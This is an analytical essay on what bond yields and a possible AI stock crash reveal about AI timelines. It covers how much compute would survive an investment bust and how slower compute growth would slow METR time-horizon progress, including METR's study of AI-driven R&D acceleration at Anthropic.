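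The jump in yields that hurt chip shares in November looks much more like a response to inflation than to expectations about AI. Consumer prices had risen faster than economists forecast for the third month in a row, and a Federal Reserve governor said he might support raising interest rates by half a point, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026). Two-year yields rose by 0.37 percentage points that week and 30-year yields by 0.21, according to STL.News. Investors who expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates soon would demand a higher yield on two-year bonds in particular, but expecting AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would give them no reason to, because those bonds repay before then.

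Economists disagree more about why yields were so high. Brooks blames government deficits. He reasons that if AI spending had been pushing yields up, they should have dropped when AI shares fell in the first week of November, but he found almost no change in long-term yields. One week is weak evidence, especially as Asianet Newsable described a rally in government bonds after that week's elections. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reported that ten-year yields had fallen by about 0.17 points during a week in mid-October when the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5 percent. That fall does not prove that AI had been raising yields either. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributed it to panicked investors buying the safest assets available.

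Companies' current spending on AI can also raise interest rates, regardless of what AI does later. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that data center investment pushes rates up, although lower housing investment was offsetting this in August. Technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds by May. According to *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* (Asia Business Daily, 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that this had about the same effect on long-term rates as a 10 percent increase in the supply of long-term government bonds. An investor could demand a higher yield for this reason while believing that AI will have very little effect on the world.

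A Reuters columnist makes a claim closer to the interest-rate argument. He thinks investors expect a long rise in productivity, and that this expectation is raising the interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI affects that rate. Even if the columnist is right, higher productivity growth is a far weaker prediction than economic growth of 30 percent a year or extinction.

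Andrews and Farboodi found that news of faster AI progress went with lower yields, which also makes it hard to read the high yields as a sign of imminent transformation. If investors had reacted to METR's report in the same way, yields should have fallen in November, other things equal. Inflation and expected Federal Reserve action explain the November jump without any change in investors' views on AI.

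### Nobody collects on extinction

Extinction risk is especially hard to infer from prices because no investor can profit from having predicted extinction. The Business Times columnist used this to explain why people bought Anthropic's shares in November despite warnings from the company's own field. The buyers may make money if the warnings are wrong, and they would not be alive to bear the loss if the warnings are right.

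Suppose a share would be worth $100 if humanity were certain to survive, and investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before it pays out. They should now pay $90. They should also pay 10 percent less for any other asset that pays out on the same date, such as a government bond, so the price of the share relative to the bond stays the same. Comparing the prices of AI shares and other assets therefore does not directly measure the chance of extinction, because relative prices depend only on the futures in which someone is alive to be paid.

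The overall level of interest rates should still rise, as Chow and colleagues argue, but if it doesn't, hardly anyone can profit by correcting the mistake. Normally, a trader who thinks a bond is overpriced can bet against it and collect when she turns out to be right. A trader who expects extinction in 2035 can collect only if other investors come to share her fear well before then and bond prices fall. Otherwise, she pays the costs of her bet for years and then dies with everyone else. She could instead spend her savings now, but one person's spending has almost no effect on interest rates.

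To test whether extinction fears could explain their results, Andrews and Farboodi compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that repay on the same date. If model releases had changed only the chance of extinction or of unlimited abundance, the relative price of the two kinds of bond should have stayed the same. It changed for bonds of nine years and longer, so changes in those chances alone cannot explain the results.

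For disasters short of extinction, fear may even raise the price of AI shares. A worker who expects AI to take her job might buy them as insurance, because they would pay off when she lost her wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) develops this idea. If many people bought AI shares for that reason, the price could fall because they had become less worried. A bust therefore does not show whether investors have become more or less afraid of AI.

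### How much a crash should change a forecast

Some people think a crash would expose inflated claims about AI. They argue that investors paid high prices because they expected AI to make workers much more productive, and that this has not happened. They think it probably will not, because today's models have basic weaknesses and each increase in computing power brings less improvement than the one before. Krugman notes that US productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average, though he does not claim that AI has reached a plateau. The argument from a crash has some force because large investors see contracts and customer renewals that outside forecasters do not, and they lose money when they are wrong.

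If falling prices are evidence against near-term AGI, the rising prices of 2025 and early 2026 were evidence for it. Someone who dismissed the boom as hype cannot consistently treat the crash as proof that AGI is not near.

Piper (2024) answered the argument in the online magazine Vox when people were already predicting an AI bust. She accepted that the next generation of very expensive models might fail to solve the problems that would justify their cost, and that many investors would then lose money. But she pointed out that valuable inventions can take decades to spread, as electricity did, and that a company's failure to make money from a technology does not show that the technology has reached its limit.

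Her main point was that policymakers should treat whether investors will profit and where AI is heading as separate questions. She argued that thousands of people will keep trying to build systems that reason as well as people, whatever happens to today's companies, because such systems would be enormously valuable and there is no reason to think they are impossible. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, told her that superintelligence is possible, although he expects it to need a new approach. She predicted that after a bust many people would say AI safety had been unnecessary, but she thought they should be glad of the extra time.

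Piper's argument rebuts the view that a bust would show that dangerous AI will never arrive. It does not show that a bust should leave timelines unchanged, and she did not claim that it does. She expected disappointing models to mean a slower transformation. How much a crash should lengthen a forecaster's timelines depends on how much more likely a crash is if AI has plateaued than if it has not.

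Suppose a forecaster starts with a 15 percent chance that AI capability is about to plateau. She thinks a crash is 80 percent likely if there is a plateau and 30 percent likely otherwise, since interest rates, competition or politics could also cause one. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, 150 have a plateau, and 120 of those have a crash. Of the 850 without a plateau, 255 have a crash. If she observes a crash, she is in one of 375 worlds, 120 of which have a plateau, so her estimate of a plateau rises from 15 to 32 percent.

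She then looks at the models and finds that they are still improving quickly. Suppose this evidence appears in half of the worlds without a plateau and a tenth of the worlds with one. That leaves 12 worlds with a plateau and about 128 without, so her estimate of the chance of a plateau drops to about 9 percent, lower than where she started. The inputs are invented, and different ones would change the results a good deal.

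| Assumptions | Chance of a plateau after the crash | After direct evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 32% | 9% |
| Crash 60% likely without a plateau | 19% | 4% |
| Crash 48% likely without a plateau | 23% | 6% |
| Crash 10% likely without a plateau | 59% | 22% |
| Starting estimate of 40% | 64% | 26% |
| Progress only twice as likely without a plateau | 32% | 19% |

History suggests that 30 percent is too low for the chance of a crash without a plateau. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that 21 of 40 industry booms ended in a crash. To match that record with the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of a crash without a plateau would have to be about 48 percent. The crash alone would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a plateau to only 23 percent.

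She can improve her estimate further if she knows what caused the crash. A fall that follows bad inflation data is about equally likely with or without a plateau, so it should leave her estimate at 15 percent. A fall that follows mass cancellations by customers whose AI agents did not work might be eight times as likely with a plateau, which would raise her estimate to 59 percent. But she should not then count the fall in prices as additional evidence beyond the cancellations, and the same applies to OpenAI's disappointing model in the autumn of 2026.

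Suppose she had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 10 percent and thinks a plateau would rule one out until then. With the original assumptions, the crash alone would lower her estimate to 8 percent. The direct evidence of progress alone would raise it to 11.4 percent. Both together would bring it to 10.8 percent, so once she has taken the evidence of progress into account, the crash lowers her estimate by about half a percentage point.

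## How much computing power a bust would leave in place

A crash in share prices is weak evidence about the technology, but a bust that cuts spending on chips could delay dangerous AI. The length of the delay would depend on how much compute already exists and how much of the planned growth companies could still cancel.

### The chips already running

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI uses the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, as a unit, so a newer chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if installation took three months, or about 12 million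 if it took six.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring total sales to as much as 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

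Most of these chips belong to companies that would probably survive a bust. Epoch AI found that the five US hyperscalers owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had about 3 percent. Everyone else, including all the neoclouds, owned roughly a fifth. So if every neocloud went bankrupt, about four-fifths of the world's AI compute would still have the same owners.

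The frontier labs own much less than they use. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | SpaceX |

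The numbers for Google and Meta are rough because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other products. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and development, after using a larger share for research the year before. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, as they did at OpenAI. A lab that got no more chips could therefore still do a great deal of research. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's.

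### From order to operation

Installing chips is the quickest step in adding compute. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and by late that year it needed only weeks. But customers reserve parts long before delivery. According to a December analysis by the credit rating agency Moody's, reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, customers have already booked almost all the memory that AI systems will use in 2027 and 2028.

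Buildings and power take much longer. The Information reported that a gigawatt of data center capacity can take years to finance and build and, by Jensen Huang's estimate, can cost as much as $50 billion. Moody's found that connecting a data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Because of these delays, several US projects are trying to generate their own electricity.

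Because of these delays, companies must have begun most of the sites that will open in 2027 well before the fall in AI shares. Many have also signed contracts for later sites. In mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly do not count as debt, including about $1 trillion of data center leases that had not yet started. A lease obliges the hyperscaler to pay once the building is ready, but the landlord may still be unable to borrow enough to finish it.

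OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast internally that it would reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to be 12 for illustration. Outside forecasters expected it to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If they were right, nearly half of the capacity OpenAI wants for 2027 will be running before the year begins, and OpenAI would keep it through a bust as long as it could pay the rent. The rest depends on other companies finishing sites and filling them with chips. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google in April 2026 likewise cover several gigawatts that will come into use over several years.

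Sites still without a power connection or tenant are the easiest to cancel, but canceling them would barely affect compute in 2027. A company that needed to save money sooner could delay its chip orders and leave a finished building partly empty. Chips take only weeks or months to install, so delaying orders would reduce compute within the same year.

### Spending plans since October

The largest spenders mostly kept to their plans. In late October, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that these add up to as much as $828 billion. Oracle planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its financial year ending in May 2027, up from $55.7 billion the year before.

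Microsoft's figure was up to a tenth lower than the roughly $190 billion it had indicated earlier, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Meta, however, raised the bottom of its range, and Alphabet said its spending would rise significantly again in 2027.

Analysts raised their estimates of 2026 AI capital spending from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But by November they were trimming their forecasts for the wider buildout, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke 2026). In a Bank of America survey that month, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more.

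Investors can make it more expensive for the companies to raise money, but their wishes are poor evidence of what the companies will do. The companies' customers showed no sign of wanting less AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large US companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget. But the survey took place between May and July, before the sell-off.

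In December, Moody's still expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, compared with over $800 billion in 2026. In October, the research firm TrendForce had forecast over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Some of the increase pays for higher prices. Meta gave rising component costs as a reason for raising its forecast earlier in the year, so its compute will grow by less than its spending suggests.

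Analysts had expected spending to level off even before the sell-off. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reported a July prediction by the bank UBS that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by 25 percent in 2027 and only 6 percent in 2028. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays close to that level until 2030. Attributing all of the slowdown in spending growth after 2027 to a bust would therefore exaggerate the bust's effect.

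By early December, the visible setbacks were fairly small: Microsoft had trimmed its plan, the loan for chips in Malaysia had been paused, and Nvidia had become more cautious about backing its customers' projects.

### Cash flow and borrowed money

A financing squeeze would stop only the spending that companies cannot cover with their own money. In their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, which PYMNTS found was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Without outside money or reserves, they could still have spent almost $199 billion. That is 86 percent of what they did spend, and nearly twice the $105.8 billion they spent in the same quarter a year earlier.

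This overstates the spending they could sustain, because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and repay debt. Moody's calculated that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, about 80 percent of what they were on course to spend in 2026. The gap will widen if current trends continue. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by only 23 percent, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

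The totals also hide large differences in the companies' ability to fund their spending. Microsoft was the only one of the five to cover its spending in the latest quarter. Alphabet could not, but it raised $85 billion by selling shares earlier in the year, and Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. Oracle, which is in a weaker position, plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders, more than two-fifths of its planned capital spending for the year. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026).

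These differences affect the labs unequally. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly use chips owned by their parent companies, which are two of the most profitable companies in the world, so a pullback by lenders would hurt these labs only if it hurt their parents. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and since the spring of 2026 also from CoreWeave and SpaceX. OpenAI depends more than the others on companies that need to borrow. Its contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, while Oracle's contracted future revenue from all customers is $664 billion. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, though it has added Google and Amazon as suppliers.

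Microsoft and Oracle also depend on OpenAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and earned $10 billion from it in the September quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. It could lose that income and still pay for its data centers. Oracle is heavily in debt and would struggle much more if OpenAI stopped paying. Its lenders might then refuse to finance other companies' data centers.

### What happens to a failed owner's chips

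A bankrupt neocloud would usually still have working chips and paying customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some owners have pledged their chips as collateral for loans, so lenders could take over the chips and sell them or keep renting them out. Lenders would have little reason to switch the chips off, because a chip costs much less to run than to buy.

An H100 costs about $25,000 and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If it runs constantly for five years, the purchase price works out to 57 cents an hour. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 11 cents, for a total of 68 cents. (Servers, buildings, staff and interest would add more.) If the owner goes bankrupt and someone else buys the chip for a quarter of its original price, the new owner needs only 25 cents an hour to cover the chip and electricity. Even an owner who cannot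 recover the purchase price would do better to rent the chip out at 30 cents an hour than to leave it idle.

Bankruptcies would therefore tend to lower the price of compute, and a lab that still had money could rent more of it than before. Rental prices would fall from a high level. They rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thoelcke reported in November that companies renting out chips still said they had customers lined up for years.

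Large amounts of compute can move between companies quickly even without a bankruptcy. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data center, which xAI had used for its own models, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In a bust, the most likely buyers or tenants for a failed company's data centers would be Google, Microsoft, Amazon and any lab with plenty of cash, so more of the world's compute would end up with a few strong companies.

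Governments could also buy bankrupt data centers. A state that wanted its own AI program might find one cheaper than a new data center, and it could keep the chips running without making a profit. US export licenses would limit where the chips could go. Ownership disputes might also leave some chips unused for months, because some data centers belong partly to outside investors through joint ventures, and those investors and the lenders could both claim the same equipment.

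### How long a chip stays useful

AI chips generally last several years, but experts disagree about how many, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so a chip stays in its fleet for several years even as the company adds newer ones.

A chip can stop being worth its cost before it breaks. Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that this may happen sooner than companies assume in their accounts, because the cost of getting a given result from an AI model is falling by a factor of 50 to 200 a year. That figure exaggerates the problem, because part of the fall comes from better models and software, which also make old chips more productive.

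The price of new chips is a better guide to what older chips can earn. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. At that rate, the same computing power costs 46 percent as much after three years, so a three-year-old chip should earn a little less than half its original rent if supply is ample. An owner with large loans could go bankrupt at that rent, but the rent would still easily cover the chip's electricity.

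Old chips can become uneconomic where electricity is scarce. Epoch AI's data imply that Nvidia's B200s, which went on sale in late 2024, need about 470 watts to do the work of one 700-watt H100, while older A100s need almost 1,300. A company that has used up its grid connection can therefore get more compute by replacing working A100s with newer chips. In a bust, companies would buy fewer new chips and have more power to spare, so they would have less reason to scrap old chips and would probably use them for longer.

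### Three years at half the spending

A simple calculation can show how much compute a deep and lasting cut in investment would take away. If the world's stock of compute is 100 at the end of 2026 and tripled during the year, 67 of the 100 is new. The other assumptions are that each dollar buys 30 percent more compute than the year before, and that chips stop working five years after the end of the year in which companies bought them, or three years in the pessimistic version.

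| Spending on chips, 2027–2029 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2029, three-year chip life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 246 | 569 | 1,281 | 1,193 |
| Follows the consensus forecast that Vanguard published | 221 | 393 | 593 | 504 |
| Falls to half the 2026 level and stays there | 142 | 196 | 262 | 173 |
| Stops completely | 99 | 96 | 89 | 0 |

If spending falls by half, the stock of computing power still grows by 42 percent in the first year and nearly doubles in two. At the end of 2029, the world has less than half the computing power in the consensus forecast. It reaches the level forecast for the end of 2027 about sixteen months late.

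Chip lifetimes hardly matter if spending continues to grow, because new chips soon outnumber old ones, but they matter a great deal if spending falls sharply. If chips last only three years, the stock of computing power would almost stop growing in 2029 if spending were halved, and would be gone by the end of that year if purchases stopped completely.

The calculation probably makes the cut look somewhat worse than it would be. When orders fall, chipmakers may lower their prices, and half the money would then buy more than half the chips. Suppliers who have already planned their production for 2027 would have a strong incentive to lower prices. But chipmakers that earned less might also spend less on designing better chips, and the yearly improvement of 30 percent could shrink.

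The leading labs' compute could also grow faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share reached 20 percent by the end of 2026 and 30 percent by the end of 2027, their combined compute would more than double in 2027, even with spending halved. They would need revenue or investors to pay for it, and a bust might deprive them of both.

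These numbers are relevant to an exchange in the comments on Benjamin Todd's newsletter post about AI stocks. A reader argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed internet technology. The reader reasoned that compute and algorithmic progress grow exponentially because investment and the number of people joining the field do, and that a bust would break both trends. The iPhone, the reader said, depended far less on outside investment. In 2017 Apple had more than $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it.

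Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed low. But he thought share prices could crash without investment falling much, since hyperscalers' revenues do not depend heavily on the business cycle. He admitted that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the post, before companies borrowed so much of the money they were investing. He also pointed out that past investment had already determined much of the coming growth in compute, so he thought a cut might take a couple of years to have any effect.

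The reader had not considered this last point, and it led them to think it less likely that lower investment and lower capability would reinforce each other enough to slow AI progress significantly.

Todd's estimate of a couple of years fits buildings and power connections better than chips. If companies halved their spending on chips at the start of 2027, the stock of chips at the end of that year would already be 36 percent smaller than under the consensus forecast. Still, the reader had good reason to doubt the feedback loop. The loop would start only if investors saw AI progress falter, and with 42 percent more compute than a year earlier, the labs might well produce better models during the bust and win investors back. OpenAI would have more trouble escaping the loop than its rivals because it would lose planned capacity if Oracle could not borrow, even if OpenAI's own sales recovered.

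## How far slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress

Even if companies halved their spending on chips, the world's stock of computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. How much that would slow AI progress depends on whether finding better methods takes more and more compute. If it does, a bust would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. If researchers, or the AI systems that help them, can keep finding better methods with the chips they already have, a bust would slow progress much less.

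### A formula for time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the pessimistic case for progress in detail. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute developers used for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate.

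Their theory has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training the model, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a lab can get the same result with half the compute. The function F converts the product of the two, called effective compute, into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

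The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β measures how much harder the next improvement is to find as methods get better.

Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate of efficiency proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency growth settles at the rate where A^β rises as fast as E^λ. From then on, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. For example, if λ/β is 0.95 and experiment compute doubles twice a year, efficiency doubles 1.9 times a year.

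The first equation then gives the growth of the time horizon, which is easiest to follow in doublings per year:

doublings of Y = γ × (doublings of C + doublings of A)

The number γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. If labs keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes

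doublings of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × doublings of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates over that period. Everything in front of the last term is then a fixed number, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

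They put γ at about 0.45 and the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. Training compute roughly quadrupled each year, which is two doublings. Multiplying the total of 3.8 doublings by γ gives 1.7 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every seven months. They calculated the efficiency figure from the other numbers, so this result doesn't test the theory. The efficiency figure is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

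### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes that a lab's methods improve only as fast as its experiment compute allows, however many researchers it has and however good they are. This rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain faster progress without growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim that their forecasts are accurate only until such an acceleration begins. Their result is therefore not evidence that software-only acceleration will not happen.

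Adding human researchers to the theory changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, the time horizon would grow about 45 percent more slowly, instead of 50 percent. In a bust, labs would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the slowdown back towards 50 percent.

The theory also assumes that methods adjust immediately to a change in compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this takes some months and that labs need more time to train and release models. The second equation shows roughly what would happen in the meantime. Suppose efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold a year, β is 1, and experiment compute suddenly stops growing. Efficiency would still rise 2.3-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, as researchers kept using their existing chips on increasingly difficult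 problems. If training compute stopped growing too, the time horizon would lengthen by about 45 percent in the first year, instead of more than tripling as on the old trend. Progress would continue for years, but much more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory: if γ is constant, each doubling of training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage among models built with the same methods. They compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after they corrected for differences in how efficiently the developers balanced model size and training data.

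The relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it came from only two families of models, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest ones. If γ falls as models grow, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and slower compute growth would cause longer delays than the simple formula implies.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of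 the growth that Whitfill and colleagues observed came from this easier range. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily, which makes extrapolation from longer horizons more reasonable.

### Seven years for a month-long task

To see what slower compute growth might do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025. Under those forecasts, the company's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers assumed the slower rate would then continue.

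On the old trend, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With OpenAI's projected compute, it would take until 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because a model's 80 percent time horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so more of the growth has to happen after compute has slowed. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline in line with their experiment, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven.

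These delays could happen without a bust. They come from a plan in which OpenAI would keep adding compute every year, but more slowly. A forecaster who already expects compute growth to slow should therefore count only the additional slowdown as an effect of a bust. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, for instance, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) already expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to slow progress, before counting any help from AI.

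A shorter example, with more recent growth rates, shows how much delay a bust might add. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) gave median estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). If the best model has a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours, reaching a month of work (167 hours) requires a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. With a doubling every 4 months, that takes 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time becomes 8 months and the same increase takes 27 months.

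Halving the growth rate of compute is a milder change than halving spending. If compute has been tripling every year, half that growth rate still means a 73 percent increase each year. If spending were halved, the world's stock of compute would grow by only 42 percent in the first year and more slowly after that. Applying the formula to the calculation in the last section shows that, after a bust, the same increase in the time horizon would take about four years, compared with about 21 months under the spending that analysts had forecast. The bust would therefore delay that increase by a little over two years. A comparison with the old trend would suggest a delay of nearly three years.

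These figures use the world's total compute, but the theory applies to the compute of the labs that build the strongest models. If the leading labs' share of the total rose as in the last section's example, their models would improve in 2027 almost as fast as under the analysts' forecast, even with spending halved. But a lab cannot keep raising its share for long.

The recent doubling time also raises a problem for the theory itself, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ is constant from the steady growth of the time horizon, and since 2024 that growth has been faster than the long-run trend. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four capability measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models showed a one-time jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. The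 fourth measure showed no acceleration.

Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A lab can raise that fraction from 1 percent to 50 percent only once. After that, it can expand this training only by getting more compute or taking it from other uses, so a cut in capital spending would slow progress more than it would have two years earlier.

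### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important evidence that progress can accelerate without faster growth in training compute comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the researchers reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

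METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

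METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026. Most of this came from Anthropic's researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI systems would soon make larger contributions on their own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

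METR's guess about AI assistance applies only to the recent part of the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in developing its Mythos Preview model to human research, and said that the AI models available at the time had given no significant help. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be a single data point reflecting an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR's later finding about compute counts against this as an explanation for the whole acceleration.

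### How strong the evidence is

METR's readers cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

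This may be a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the secret improvements depend on growing amounts of compute, which is the main thing a forecaster would need to know to predict the effect of a bust.

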